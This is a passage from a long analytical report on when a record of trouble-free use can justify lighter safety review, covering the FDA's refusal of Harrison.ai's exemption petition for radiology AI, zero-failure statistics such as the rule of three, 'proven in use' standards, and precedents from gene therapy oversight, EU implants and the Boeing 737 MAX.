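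HHS had not considered the FDA's four factors or, apparently, any recalls. The FDA found no sign that HHS had told it about the proposal before publishing. The resulting proposal made some basic mistakes. It listed a long-term oxygenator, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood, under two product codes, both wrong. It also used a power that applies only to class II devices to exempt an unclassified device.

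The pandemic was a poor precedent in any case. The FDA temporarily allowed manufacturers to modify ventilators and similar devices without a new 510(k) if this would not create undue risk in light of the emergency. A modified ventilator may be a reasonable risk when the alternative is no ventilator, but that does not show that the review was unnecessary in normal times.

In 2020, the FDA had itself cited ten years without a report on image-detection software. Its case differed from the HHS proposal mainly in that the agency had also reviewed these products individually for two decades, consulted expert panels and kept the 510(k) requirement. But its answer to the commenter who wanted postmarket data has the same flaw that the agency later found in the HHS proposal. An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety if it covers few uses or if people would have reported few of the failures.

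### Harrison.ai's case

Harrison.ai's petition covered four types of radiology software: programs that detect possible disease, programs that help diagnose it, programs that do both, and programs that alert staff to urgent cases. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the company presented its plan as building on one from the first Trump administration. The petition was more careful than the HHS proposal because it attached conditions and kept the existing controls for each type of software.

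The American College of Radiology (2026) lists the conditions in its comment to the FDA. A manufacturer would need an earlier clearance and would have to monitor performance after release, let users export the AI's results, and include the instructions in the software. It could sell only to sites that trained their staff on the device, and the main users would have to be qualified to read the images without it. The ordinary 510(k) route would remain open.

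The company mainly argued that American patients lack access to AI tools available abroad. Two Massachusetts General Hospital doctors with ties to Harrison.ai through board service and joint research make the same argument in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026). Harrison.ai's chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised for only five in the United States. One review they cite found that 97% of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Another found that the FDA had authorised one of 26 AI devices for digital pathology that were available in Europe and Britain.

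These figures show a large gap in availability, but they don't measure how much patients lose because of it. Some of the products sold in Europe may be excellent, and others may be sold there because European rules required less evidence.

Harrison.ai also objects to the cost of testing programs that look for many findings at once. The FDA often expects a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which a group of radiologists reads the same set of scans with and without the software. If a company needed 100 confirmed cases of each finding, a five-finding program would require up to 500 cases and a 124-finding program up to 12,400, depending on how many scans showed several findings. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, the company argued in its petition that an exemption would let manufacturers choose studies of many findings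 together, which are closer to how radiologists work.

This seems a reasonable complaint about the evidence standard, but it is a weaker argument for an exemption, because the FDA could accept a different kind of study and still review the results before the product goes on sale.

### The comments on both sides

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most opposed to the exemption. Support came largely from companies that stood to benefit. Lunit, which sells radiology AI, told the agency that repeating the 510(k) process "for every minor software update or new lesion type" brings diminishing returns for experienced manufacturers. But a new lesion type needs new training data and test cases, while a minor update may leave accuracy almost unchanged. Quibim, another vendor, supported the exemption if it came with transparency and training requirements, arguing that the current system forces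 companies to seek clearance for one finding at a time, which gives radiologists a collection of separate tools.

RevealDx, a vendor that had just obtained an FDA clearance, asked the agency to reject the petition entirely because nobody had established how well monitoring after release works for these products. The Coalition for Health AI, whose nearly 3,000 member organisations include more than 200 health systems, said the current framework filters out poorly performing algorithms. A patient group quoted in Radiology Business called the plan "a dangerous gamble with patient lives".

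The RSNA objected that the exemption would cover more than small changes to familiar products. A company could release a program with a new architecture or new sources of data without outside review. If the program then missed findings without warning, a different program's earlier success would not help doctors notice.

The American College of Radiology took a middle position and set out what the FDA should change if it granted the exemption. Its members worried that responsibility for checking the software would pass to hospitals, which get no dedicated payment for that work. A large hospital might manage, but a small practice would mostly have to trust the manufacturer. The College therefore wanted exempt products to report to an independent national registry. Pooling the data could reveal a fault that no single clinic could see. If the registry covered 20 clinics like the invented one,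 the update would raise their combined yearly misses from about 100 to 150, far more than the chance variation of about ten.

An exemption would also end the public 510(k) summaries for these products, which researchers such as Almarie and colleagues rely on to trace predicates and check what tests companies ran. The College wanted a published description of each exempt device to replace the summaries.

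The College also suggested that if only qualified radiologists could use the software, the FDA might no longer need proof that it improves their reading, and could rely on its accuracy when tested alone. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* favours a similar change. This suggestion is harder to defend, because the radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study were qualified and the software still did not help them. A program that is accurate when tested alone can be useless in practice if it mostly marks cancers that radiologists would have found anyway, or if they learn to ignore its marks.

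### Why the FDA refused

The FDA had to answer the petition within 180 days or the exemption would take effect. Harrison.ai filed on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, so the deadline was about 20 April 2026. The comment period ended on 27 February, which left the agency about seven weeks. A separate rule gave it 120 days from its December notice to publish a decision, or until 28 April, but if it had waited that long, the exemption could already have taken effect.

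The FDA refused the petition on 1 April in a 16-page reply, concluding that it failed on all four factors. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026), the agency found that the devices still carry real risks, that it is not yet clear for every use what makes them work safely and well, and that a change could make a significant difference to how safe or effective a device is, or even put it in another class.

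Harrison.ai had argued that few adverse events were on record for these types of software. The FDA answered that people do not record failures such as false positives as adverse events, according to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026). The American College of Radiology had explained that a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes the correct interpretation in the patient's report and moves on to the next case, rarely stopping to notify the FDA.

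The agency added that its own review "may play a role in reducing" the number of recalls and adverse events. This is plausible, but taken alone it would mean that no record could ever justify an exemption, because a bad record would show that the devices need review and a good one would show that review is working. The FDA could avoid this problem by looking at places where similar products face lighter review. Harrison.ai says its products are available in more than 40 countries, and it wants the FDA to accept more data from abroad. A comparison of its 124-finding program with patients' confirmed diagnoses would be far better evidence than a low number of complaints, but the company's public reply to the refusal gives no accuracy figures from those countries.

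The FDA also rejected the idea that monitoring could replace review. Each manufacturer would have written its own monitoring plan and decided what to do about any problem it found, and Carey reports that the petition gave the agency no mechanism for evaluating individual plans. The FDA called this inconsistent with the statute and bad for public health. Harrison.ai had claimed that the agency already had the necessary powers, since it had granted a partial exemption in 2018 and the law allows postmarket surveillance as a special control. One difference, though, may be that Harrison.ai's exemption would have depended on who makes the device, whereas the partial exemption the FDA granted for optical systems in 2020 depends on how people use them.

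The administration that issued the refusal wanted fewer barriers for health AI companies, and the new head of the FDA's digital health centre had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary, according to Aguilar. The agency suggested that companies use change plans agreed in advance, so that they can make specified updates without a new submission each time.

### A product's record and a developer's record

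Harrison.ai was asking the FDA to treat a developer's past success as evidence about its future products. This has some merit, because a company that has been through a 510(k) has probably learned how to document software, track faults and handle complaints, which are useful skills for any device.

The FDA pointed to skills that may not carry over. A developer has to understand how doctors will use the particular product, collect scans that represent the right patients, and decide what counts as the correct answer for each scan. That answer might be a biopsy result for a suspected cancer, or the agreement of several specialists for another condition. The agency also noted that a company with a clearance may have no experience with the processes behind the cleared device. It might, for instance, have bought the product.

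The petition would have let a company with a clearance for detection, diagnosis or combined software qualify for exemptions in all three groups, because their special controls are similar. The FDA replied that the tests are different. A detection program has to find suspicious spots on a whole image, so its test must count the ones it misses. A diagnostic program might only score a spot the radiologist has already picked out, so a company could test one well without ever having measured missed findings.

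The American College of Radiology also saw a risk that companies would submit an easy product to obtain a qualifying clearance, then release more complex ones without review. It proposed that a clearance count only towards devices of the same type, in a related clinical area and with technology of similar risk. A clearance for a conventional network built for one task would not qualify a general-purpose foundation model unless that model did a similar task. A company with a clearance for chest X-rays could not use it to release a chest CT product without review, but a company with a clearance for chest CT could use it for abdominal CT. Allowing the move from chest to abdominal CT seems generous, because the organs and diseases are different even if the scanner is the same.

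These conditions bring the developer's record closer to a product's record. If the earlier product did the same task with the same technology on the same kind of scan, its performance would be some evidence of how the new one would perform, but the exemption would then cover much less of what Harrison.ai wanted to release.

The FDA's best evidence against relying on developers came from one product code. It had put every submission under that code on hold, partly over performance testing, even though many of the manufacturers already had a clearance. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says this covers all submissions filed, but Carey's account of the letter refers only to those the FDA eventually cleared, which would mean that every company counted did satisfy the reviewers in the end. Some may have corrected a real weakness, and others may only have supplied a missing analysis. Harrison.ai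 suggests another possibility, that companies often remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to the FDA's concerns. The agency does not systematically track these changes.

The figure shows that a previous clearance does not prevent problems with the next submission. Experience might still make a difference, but when reviewers put every submission on hold, experienced and inexperienced companies have the same hold rate. To find out, the FDA could compare the number and severity of each group's deficiencies, and how often fixing them changed the product. If experienced companies had fewer serious deficiencies, that would support a shorter review for them, though probably not an exemption.

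## How much trouble-free use is enough evidence

In 2020 the FDA cited ten years without an incident report when it lightened review of mammogram software. In 2021 it rejected a count of such reports as grounds for exempting 83 other device types. It didn't say in either case how many trouble-free uses would have been enough. A simple formula gives the number if uses are independent, the product stays the same and someone reports every failure, but few AI products come close to meeting those conditions.

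### The rule of three

If hospitals use a program 300 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be above zero. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at a higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

To find the bound for any number of uses, let *p* be the failure rate and *N* the number of independent uses. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

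(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *Np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular disaster can rule out only rates above about 3%. One failure in *N* uses raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*N*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*N*.

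The 95% means that a product with a true rate above the bound would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, so someone with good reason to distrust the product could still doubt it after seeing the record.

If a failure rate of 3/*N* is still plausible after *N* uses without a failure, the next *N* uses could produce three failures on average. So a year without a failure doesn't rule out an average of three the next year at the same level of use. This holds whether the product has a thousand users or a billion.

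The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a system has ten parts, and each has worked *N* times without failing. Adding the ten bounds gives 30/*N*, but the correct bound on the combined rate is still about 3/*N*, because ten clean records are stronger evidence than one. The rule can also mislead a regulator who compares products. A new program with 1,000 trouble-free uses has a bound of 0.3%, and an old one with 100,000 has a bound of 0.003%, even if the new one is safer.

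### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose people report only a fraction *r* of failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that a use leads to a report is *rp*. An absence of reports over *N* uses then shows only that *rp* is below about 3/*N*, so the bound on the failure rate becomes about 3/(*rN*).

The table applies this to a million uses without a reported failure. The reporting rates are illustrations, not measurements.

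| Share of failures reported | Equivalent number of fully checked uses | Upper bound, failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 60 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If only 5% of failures are reported, a million uses with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above about 60 per million. If no failures are ever reported, those million uses don't rule out any failure rate. Regulators seldom know the reporting rate *r*, and a regulator who assumes it is 5% when it is actually 1% will calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that is a fifth of what it should be.

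The middle column suggests a way to learn about a product from fewer uses. If only 1% of failures lead to reports, carefully checking 10,000 randomly chosen uses is as informative as waiting for complaints from a million uses. Researchers have done something similar with cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a US field trial of crash-warning systems that recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts later used the records to separate valid alerts from false and missed ones.

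That separation matters because *r* differs between kinds of failure, and is probably much lower for missed cancers than for false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that when a record counts failures without giving their type, even deliberately cautious use of the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Why rare, severe harms defeat the method

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that record, and did the same for injuries and crashes.

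| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row's figure of about 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. A larger fleet would take less time but would have to cover the same number of miles.

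The test for deaths is also hard to pass, even for a car that is safer than a human driver. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a car as safe as a human would complete that distance without a death only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would do so about 22% of the time. A regulator who required a record with no deaths could therefore reject many cars that would save lives.

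The test distances needed to assess crash rates are manageable, but many human crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 human crashes per 100 million miles when unreported ones are included, twice the reported rate. A self-driving car that logs every minor collision will therefore look worse than it should when compared with the reported human rate.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter target, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft failing at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of its many critical systems. But under the rule of three, showing that the software meets the target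 would take three billion hours without a failure, which is the combined lifetime flying of about 30 such fleets.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. After watching a program run for *t* hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure are therefore not enough to predict that it will run for another million.

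Finding and fixing faults along the way does not remove the need for long trouble-free use. The faults that cause errors most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the risk by less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, testers had spent about 22 hours testing for each hour the system could run on average without failing. After 130 failures, they had spent about 70. In some large systems, around a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't may be another long run without failure.

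### "Proven in use" rules

Safety engineers already have formal rules for relying on a good record. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, normally require manufacturers to follow a prescribed development process. A component that was not developed that way can qualify as "proven in use" if it has a long enough service history.

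Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* calculates how many hours of failure-free use are needed. At the second of IEC 61508's four safety levels, the strictest target is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a failure, which matches the standard's own table. Showing it with 99% confidence takes 46 million. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, so 12 million hours are enough for the same failure rate.

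Hours of trouble-free use count only if they come from the same product the manufacturer now wants to use. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the compiled software and the processor must be identical to those in the record, and the record may have to cover a year or more. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* adds that the manufacturer must have collected failure data adequately and may use the component only for the functions and interfaces that qualify. If the manufacturer patches the software, it can't automatically count the old version's hours toward the new one.

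A new operating environment doesn't automatically invalidate the old record. The manufacturer has to analyse how each difference could affect safety, and the record loses its value if the differences matter. Analog Devices notes that the standard gives little help in deciding which differences matter, and suggests considering factors such as temperature, processor speed and the range of inputs. For a program that reads scans, a change in the range of inputs would include new patients and new scanners.

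*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* considers the approach acceptable for machine learning. But if the software must be identical, a network would need a new record of trouble-free use each time its developer retrained it. The older programs' record, which the FDA relied on for mammogram software in 2020, would not have met that requirement.

Nuclear regulators give service history a smaller role. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, bases the safety case on evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. Operating experience "may support" the case for existing software. The same positions apply to AI. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a British guideline under which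 nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate protection.

### How AI breaks the assumptions

When a million people use the same AI model, the developer may get fewer than a million independent tests, because many uses may share a condition that determines whether the model fails. Running identical copies is not a problem in itself if the uses are a random sample of future ones.

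Suppose a program reads a million scans at 20 hospitals without a failure, but its reliability depends mainly on each hospital's scanner. For that kind of fault, the developer has closer to 20 tests than a million. The exact formula, which is better than the rule of three for so few tests, gives an upper bound of 14%, so the program could still fail regularly at up to one in seven new hospitals.

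Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. They found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. Roughly, a long run without failures may mean the software is reliable, or that it has not yet run in the conditions that make it fail repeatedly. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

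Using a second AI model to check the first helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently. Some inputs are harder, so when one program fails, the others are more likely to fail too. AI models trained on similar data might well share more weaknesses than those programs did.

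Shared faults can also cause many failures at once, which a failure rate doesn't show. A rate of ten per million could mean ten unrelated errors spread over a year, or ten on the same afternoon because every copy of the model made the same mistake about one event. Hospitals and emergency services could probably cope much more easily with errors spread over a year.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays fixed, but attackers can change it. A million ordinary conversations in which a model never gives instructions for a weapon reveal little about whether it would give them to someone who tries a thousand phrasings. If that person finds one that works and publishes it, the failure rate will depend on how many people copy it. As ordinary users come to trust a model, they may also give it harder tasks and check its answers less often, so failures could become more common while people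 report a smaller share of them.

Developers also update models often, and a record of trouble-free use with an old version may not apply to the new one. A hospital can keep a fixed version of a diagnostic program, but someone who uses a model over the internet may not know when it has changed.

Some errors stay hidden even if the developer logs every use. When a safety monitor stops a car, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have crashed. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct the missing outcome, often by simulation, and that the answer depends on the simulation's assumptions. The same difficulty arises whenever someone acts on an AI system's output before the truth is known.

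### How far prior knowledge can replace trouble-free use

People can trust a product without a long record if they understand how it works, as with the elastic bandage. Engineers who build a bridge to carry more than its expected load can also be fairly confident that it will hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have little comparable assurance with software, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under increasing strain.

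Bayesian statistics can combine existing knowledge about a technique with its record of trouble-free use. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When there are no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify every detail of their prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal, which in the paper's example is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring result.

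In this example, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt, 1 − *θ*, at a death rate just above the human rate *p*, where a clean record does least to expose it. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is approximately:

*θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The table shows how many miles it takes to reach 95%. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from their formula.

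| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior. Starting at 90% cuts the distance by three-quarters, but the driving only raises confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the 90%. Assessors can use the method to see how much they are relying on prior belief, but they need other evidence that the belief is right.

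A single death also greatly increases the driving required. To show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who started out 90% confident that the car met its safety goal would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is better than the original goal.

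Zhao and colleagues also considered a case in which the developer releases a new version after the old one has completed its 69 million miles. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than the old version's total because the assessor has no separate reason to believe that the new version meets the engineering goal. Even a small doubt about an update can therefore require a lot more testing, which is a problem for AI products whose developers update them every few months.

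Some statisticians dislike worst-case reasoning. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that assessors should use all their information and report the full range of uncertainty. This is good advice for someone making their own decision, but it suits a regulator less well, because much of the prior information comes from a company that wants approval, and a method that relies on only one or two defensible statements is easier to check.

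A developer's track record is weak justification for the 90% figure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes give 6/7, or about 86%, and only if the next product is similar to the earlier ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software. This also counts against Harrison.ai's argument that one clearance shows a manufacturer can be trusted with its next product.

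Zhao and colleagues look instead to simple safety systems built around the AI, such as one that stops a car. If these systems don't use machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Understanding how a neural network reaches its answers could help in the same way if it ruled out particular kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues note that, despite intense research, engineers could not yet prove that a neural network's design was correct. Partial understanding might still justify lighter testing for the failures it covers, but not for others.

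Even good prior knowledge can replace only some of the testing. In the self-driving example it reduced the testing needed by a factor of four, but for very rare failures the gap between the testing needed and the testing available can be a factor of thousands. Littlewood and Strigini give the case of a program that should typically run for a million hours before failing, when testers have only a thousand hours. An assessor essentially has to believe that the program meets the target before testing begins in order to be confident of it afterward.

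Developers can limit the harm while evidence accumulates by releasing a product in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for self-driving cars in which each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited further period, and the fleet expands accordingly. This works well when failures harm a few people at a time and someone notices them. It offers little protection against a failure so severe that even one would be unacceptable, because such a failure may never occur in a small release but could still occur in a large one.

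## How gene therapy, European implants and aircraft faced the same decision

US officials ended the special review of gene therapy in 2019 because they judged that the technique was no longer new. They did not work out how many trouble-free trials would be enough. European regulators ease the rules for some implants because doctors have long used them, and aviation regulators reassess a modified aircraft mainly where its design has changed.

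### Gene therapy: when a technique stops being new

Gene therapy introduces genetic material into a patient's cells, often carried by a modified virus called a vector. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) traces its special oversight to 1974, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The RAC later began reviewing proposed human trials. It met in public and included ethicists as well as scientists. According to CancerNetwork's *NIH plans to disband RAC*, the FDA would not consider a gene therapy proposal until the RAC had approved it.

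The first review was slow. In 1988 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) split over an experiment that would put a foreign gene into a patient, and the NIH director asked for a unanimous decision. The surgeon who led the experiment recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that his team supplied more data and won approval that December by 13–0 with one abstention. A lawsuit then delayed the first treatment until May 1989.

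NIH began to withdraw this review within a decade. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed to decide jointly which trials the RAC should examine. The next year the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC because the FDA already had legal authority over the trials. After receiving 71 written comments, NIH adopted a compromise, which it set out in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997). The RAC would still discuss novel trials in public but could no longer approve or block them.

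In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a genetic liver disease, died four days after receiving gene therapy in a trial. The virus used to deliver the gene had set off an extreme immune response. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, researchers considered this kind of viral vector reasonably safe at the time, although two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests. In other trials, five patients later developed leukaemia caused by the treatment, and one of them died.

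NIH gave the RAC a stronger role after Gelsinger's death. The committee had lost power two years before he died, but it had already approved the trial in 1995. The case is therefore better evidence that reviewers can be wrong about a vector they think they understand than that the committee's loss of power led to the death.

By 2013 researchers had run hundreds of trials, and the RAC was selecting only about 20% of new ones for public review. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether even this was still necessary. The resulting report, the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), concluded that the main early fears had not come true. Gene therapy had not created infectious diseases, accidentally altered the DNA that patients pass to their children, or harmed the wider public. The Institute recommended public review only if other bodies could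 not review a trial adequately and at least one of these conditions applied:

- the trial would be the first in people to use a particular vector, genetic material or delivery method;
- its safety data came from a new kind of laboratory or animal model of unknown value;
- the treatment might be toxic in ways that were not widely known.

All three conditions concern what reviewers do not know rather than how badly patients could be hurt, so a treatment with severe but familiar risks would meet none of them. Gelsinger's trial might also have met none if reviewers had shared the common view of its vector.

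NIH adopted the conditions in 2016 but changed who could start a review. The Institute had wanted the NIH director's office to select exceptional trials for review. Under the final rules (NIH, 2016), a local ethics or biosafety committee normally had to request a review, though the director could still start one. Some commenters complained that "novelty" was hard to define, and NIH replied that a fast-moving field needed flexible criteria.

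The RAC then reviewed three of the next 275 trials (RAPS, 2018). At the earlier rate of 20%, it would have reviewed about 55. The drop could mean that few trials were exceptional, but one commenter suggested that RAC members would have selected more for review if NIH had let them. A local committee that lacks the expertise to judge a trial may also fail to see that it needs help.

In August 2018 Francis Collins, then NIH director, and Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, proposed ending the RAC's review of individual trials. MDedge's *Feds aim to streamline gene therapy oversight* gives their reasons: researchers were reporting the same information to two agencies, the FDA had approved three gene therapies, and it had more than 700 active applications to test others. The duplication is the strongest reason. The three approvals suggest that the FDA had learned to judge such products, but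 the 700 applications show only that many more were being developed.

NIH (2019) made the change the following April, after receiving 43 comments, few of which fully supported or opposed it. It accepted that clinical research always carries risk but said there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of this field. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep the review. By contrast, the FDA has to find that review is unnecessary before it exempts a device at a company's request.

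NIH could justify the lower bar more easily because other reviews remained. A gene therapy trial still needed authorisation from the FDA and approval from local ethics and biosafety committees. Harrison.ai's petition, by contrast, would have removed the only review its new products faced before sale.

Nancy King, a former RAC member, objected to NIH that local committees still needed guidance. In an interview with Young, she accepted that adding a gene to a patient's cells was no longer novel enough to justify keeping the RAC, but said that gene editing had "changed the landscape". Jesse Gelsinger's father, Paul, asked NIH not to let history repeat itself. Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher who supported the change, still wanted a complete registry of how many patients had received each treatment. NIH instead stopped updating its public database of trials, so outsiders lost a way to spot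 problems across trials.

Kahn and Mastroianni, in *Sunset on the RAC*, thought it might well be time to end the review, but objected that nobody had set out principles or a mechanism for deciding this. Both had served on the RAC, and Kahn had also served on the Institute of Medicine's panel. They warned that officials would be more reluctant to impose special oversight on the next technology without a clear way to end it. This seems a good argument for writing the conditions for release at the start, before anyone knows which companies will benefit.

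NIH had promised that a new committee would take over the RAC's role as a public forum and discuss emerging biotechnologies in general. That committee lasted about six years. Officials told its members in May 2025 that it would close, and it last met that September. Finch and Gostin, who regret the closure, note that the NIH director promised "alternative avenues" for public discussion but did not make clear what they were. Gostin had chaired the Institute of Medicine panel that recommended NIH consider broader oversight of this kind.

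### European implants: a long record and a stable design

EU law normally requires a manufacturer to study an implant in patients before selling it. The law exempts some familiar implants by name, including sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws and plates, if the manufacturer has enough clinical data from other sources. It also refers to "well-established technologies" without defining them.

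The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2020-6* (2020), official guidance that is not legally binding, supplies a definition. A well-established technology has to meet all four criteria:

1. Its design is relatively simple, common and stable.
2. Devices of its general kind have well-known safety and no past association with safety problems.
3. Its clinical performance is well known, and devices of its kind are standard care, with little change in what doctors use them for or in the state of the art.
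4. It has been on the market for a long time.

The other criteria make the long record more useful. Twenty years of experience with a bone screw is much better evidence about the next bone screw if the design and the operation have hardly changed. Surgical mesh, for example, had a long history in hernia repair before surgeons used it in the pelvic floor, which is the kind of change in use that the third criterion should identify.

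Two smaller exemptions also apply to the listed implants. Manufacturers do not have to provide the card that tells patients which implant they have received. The notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices in Europe, can examine the technical files for a sample of these products instead of every one. Manufacturers still have to evaluate clinical data and monitor their products after sale.

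The Coordination Group ranks twelve kinds of evidence, from high-quality studies in patients down to laboratory tests. A manufacturer seeking certification under the current law for an implant sold under the old one normally needs evidence of at least the fourth rank, meaning studies that may have flaws but still give measurable results. If the implant uses a well-established technology, the manufacturer may be able to combine lower-ranked evidence instead, such as experience with similar devices.

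The Group warns that, even for these products, a low ratio of complaints to devices sold generally cannot prove safety. Its reasons are much the same as those the FDA gave in 2021 for rejecting adverse-event counts.

Familiar devices can also have little evidence behind them, because researchers have little reason to study a product that seems to work and has not changed. The Group therefore expects some manufacturers to collect new clinical data on devices they have sold for decades.

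On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the lists of named products with a legal definition of a "well-established technology device". According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*, the definition would replace the lists in three articles of the law, which cover implant cards, checks on technical files and studies in patients. Manufacturers would also no longer have to write a summary of safety and clinical performance for these devices, according to Gleiss Lutz.

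A list is easy to apply but goes out of date. A definition can cover a suitable product that nobody thought to list, but someone has to decide whether each product fits. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that words such as "simple", "stable" and "long history" are open to interpretation. The manufacturer would presumably judge first and the notified body would check that judgement, so two similar implants could receive different treatment. Dropping the summary would also make such differences harder for outsiders to see.

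The Commission made the proposal after an evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. It was still going through this process in March 2026, when Amand-Eeckhout (2026) described it for the Parliament's research service.

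### The Boeing 737 MAX: how much has changed?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new aircraft model before an airline can fly it. A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate instead of issuing a new one. Under the changed-product rule, the changed parts and any parts affected by the change must normally meet the latest safety standards. The manufacturer can use older standards if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or would add little to safety.

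The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of the aircraft, as a change to that type, and the FAA agreed in March 2017. The MAX had new engines, changes to the structure that carried them, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail.

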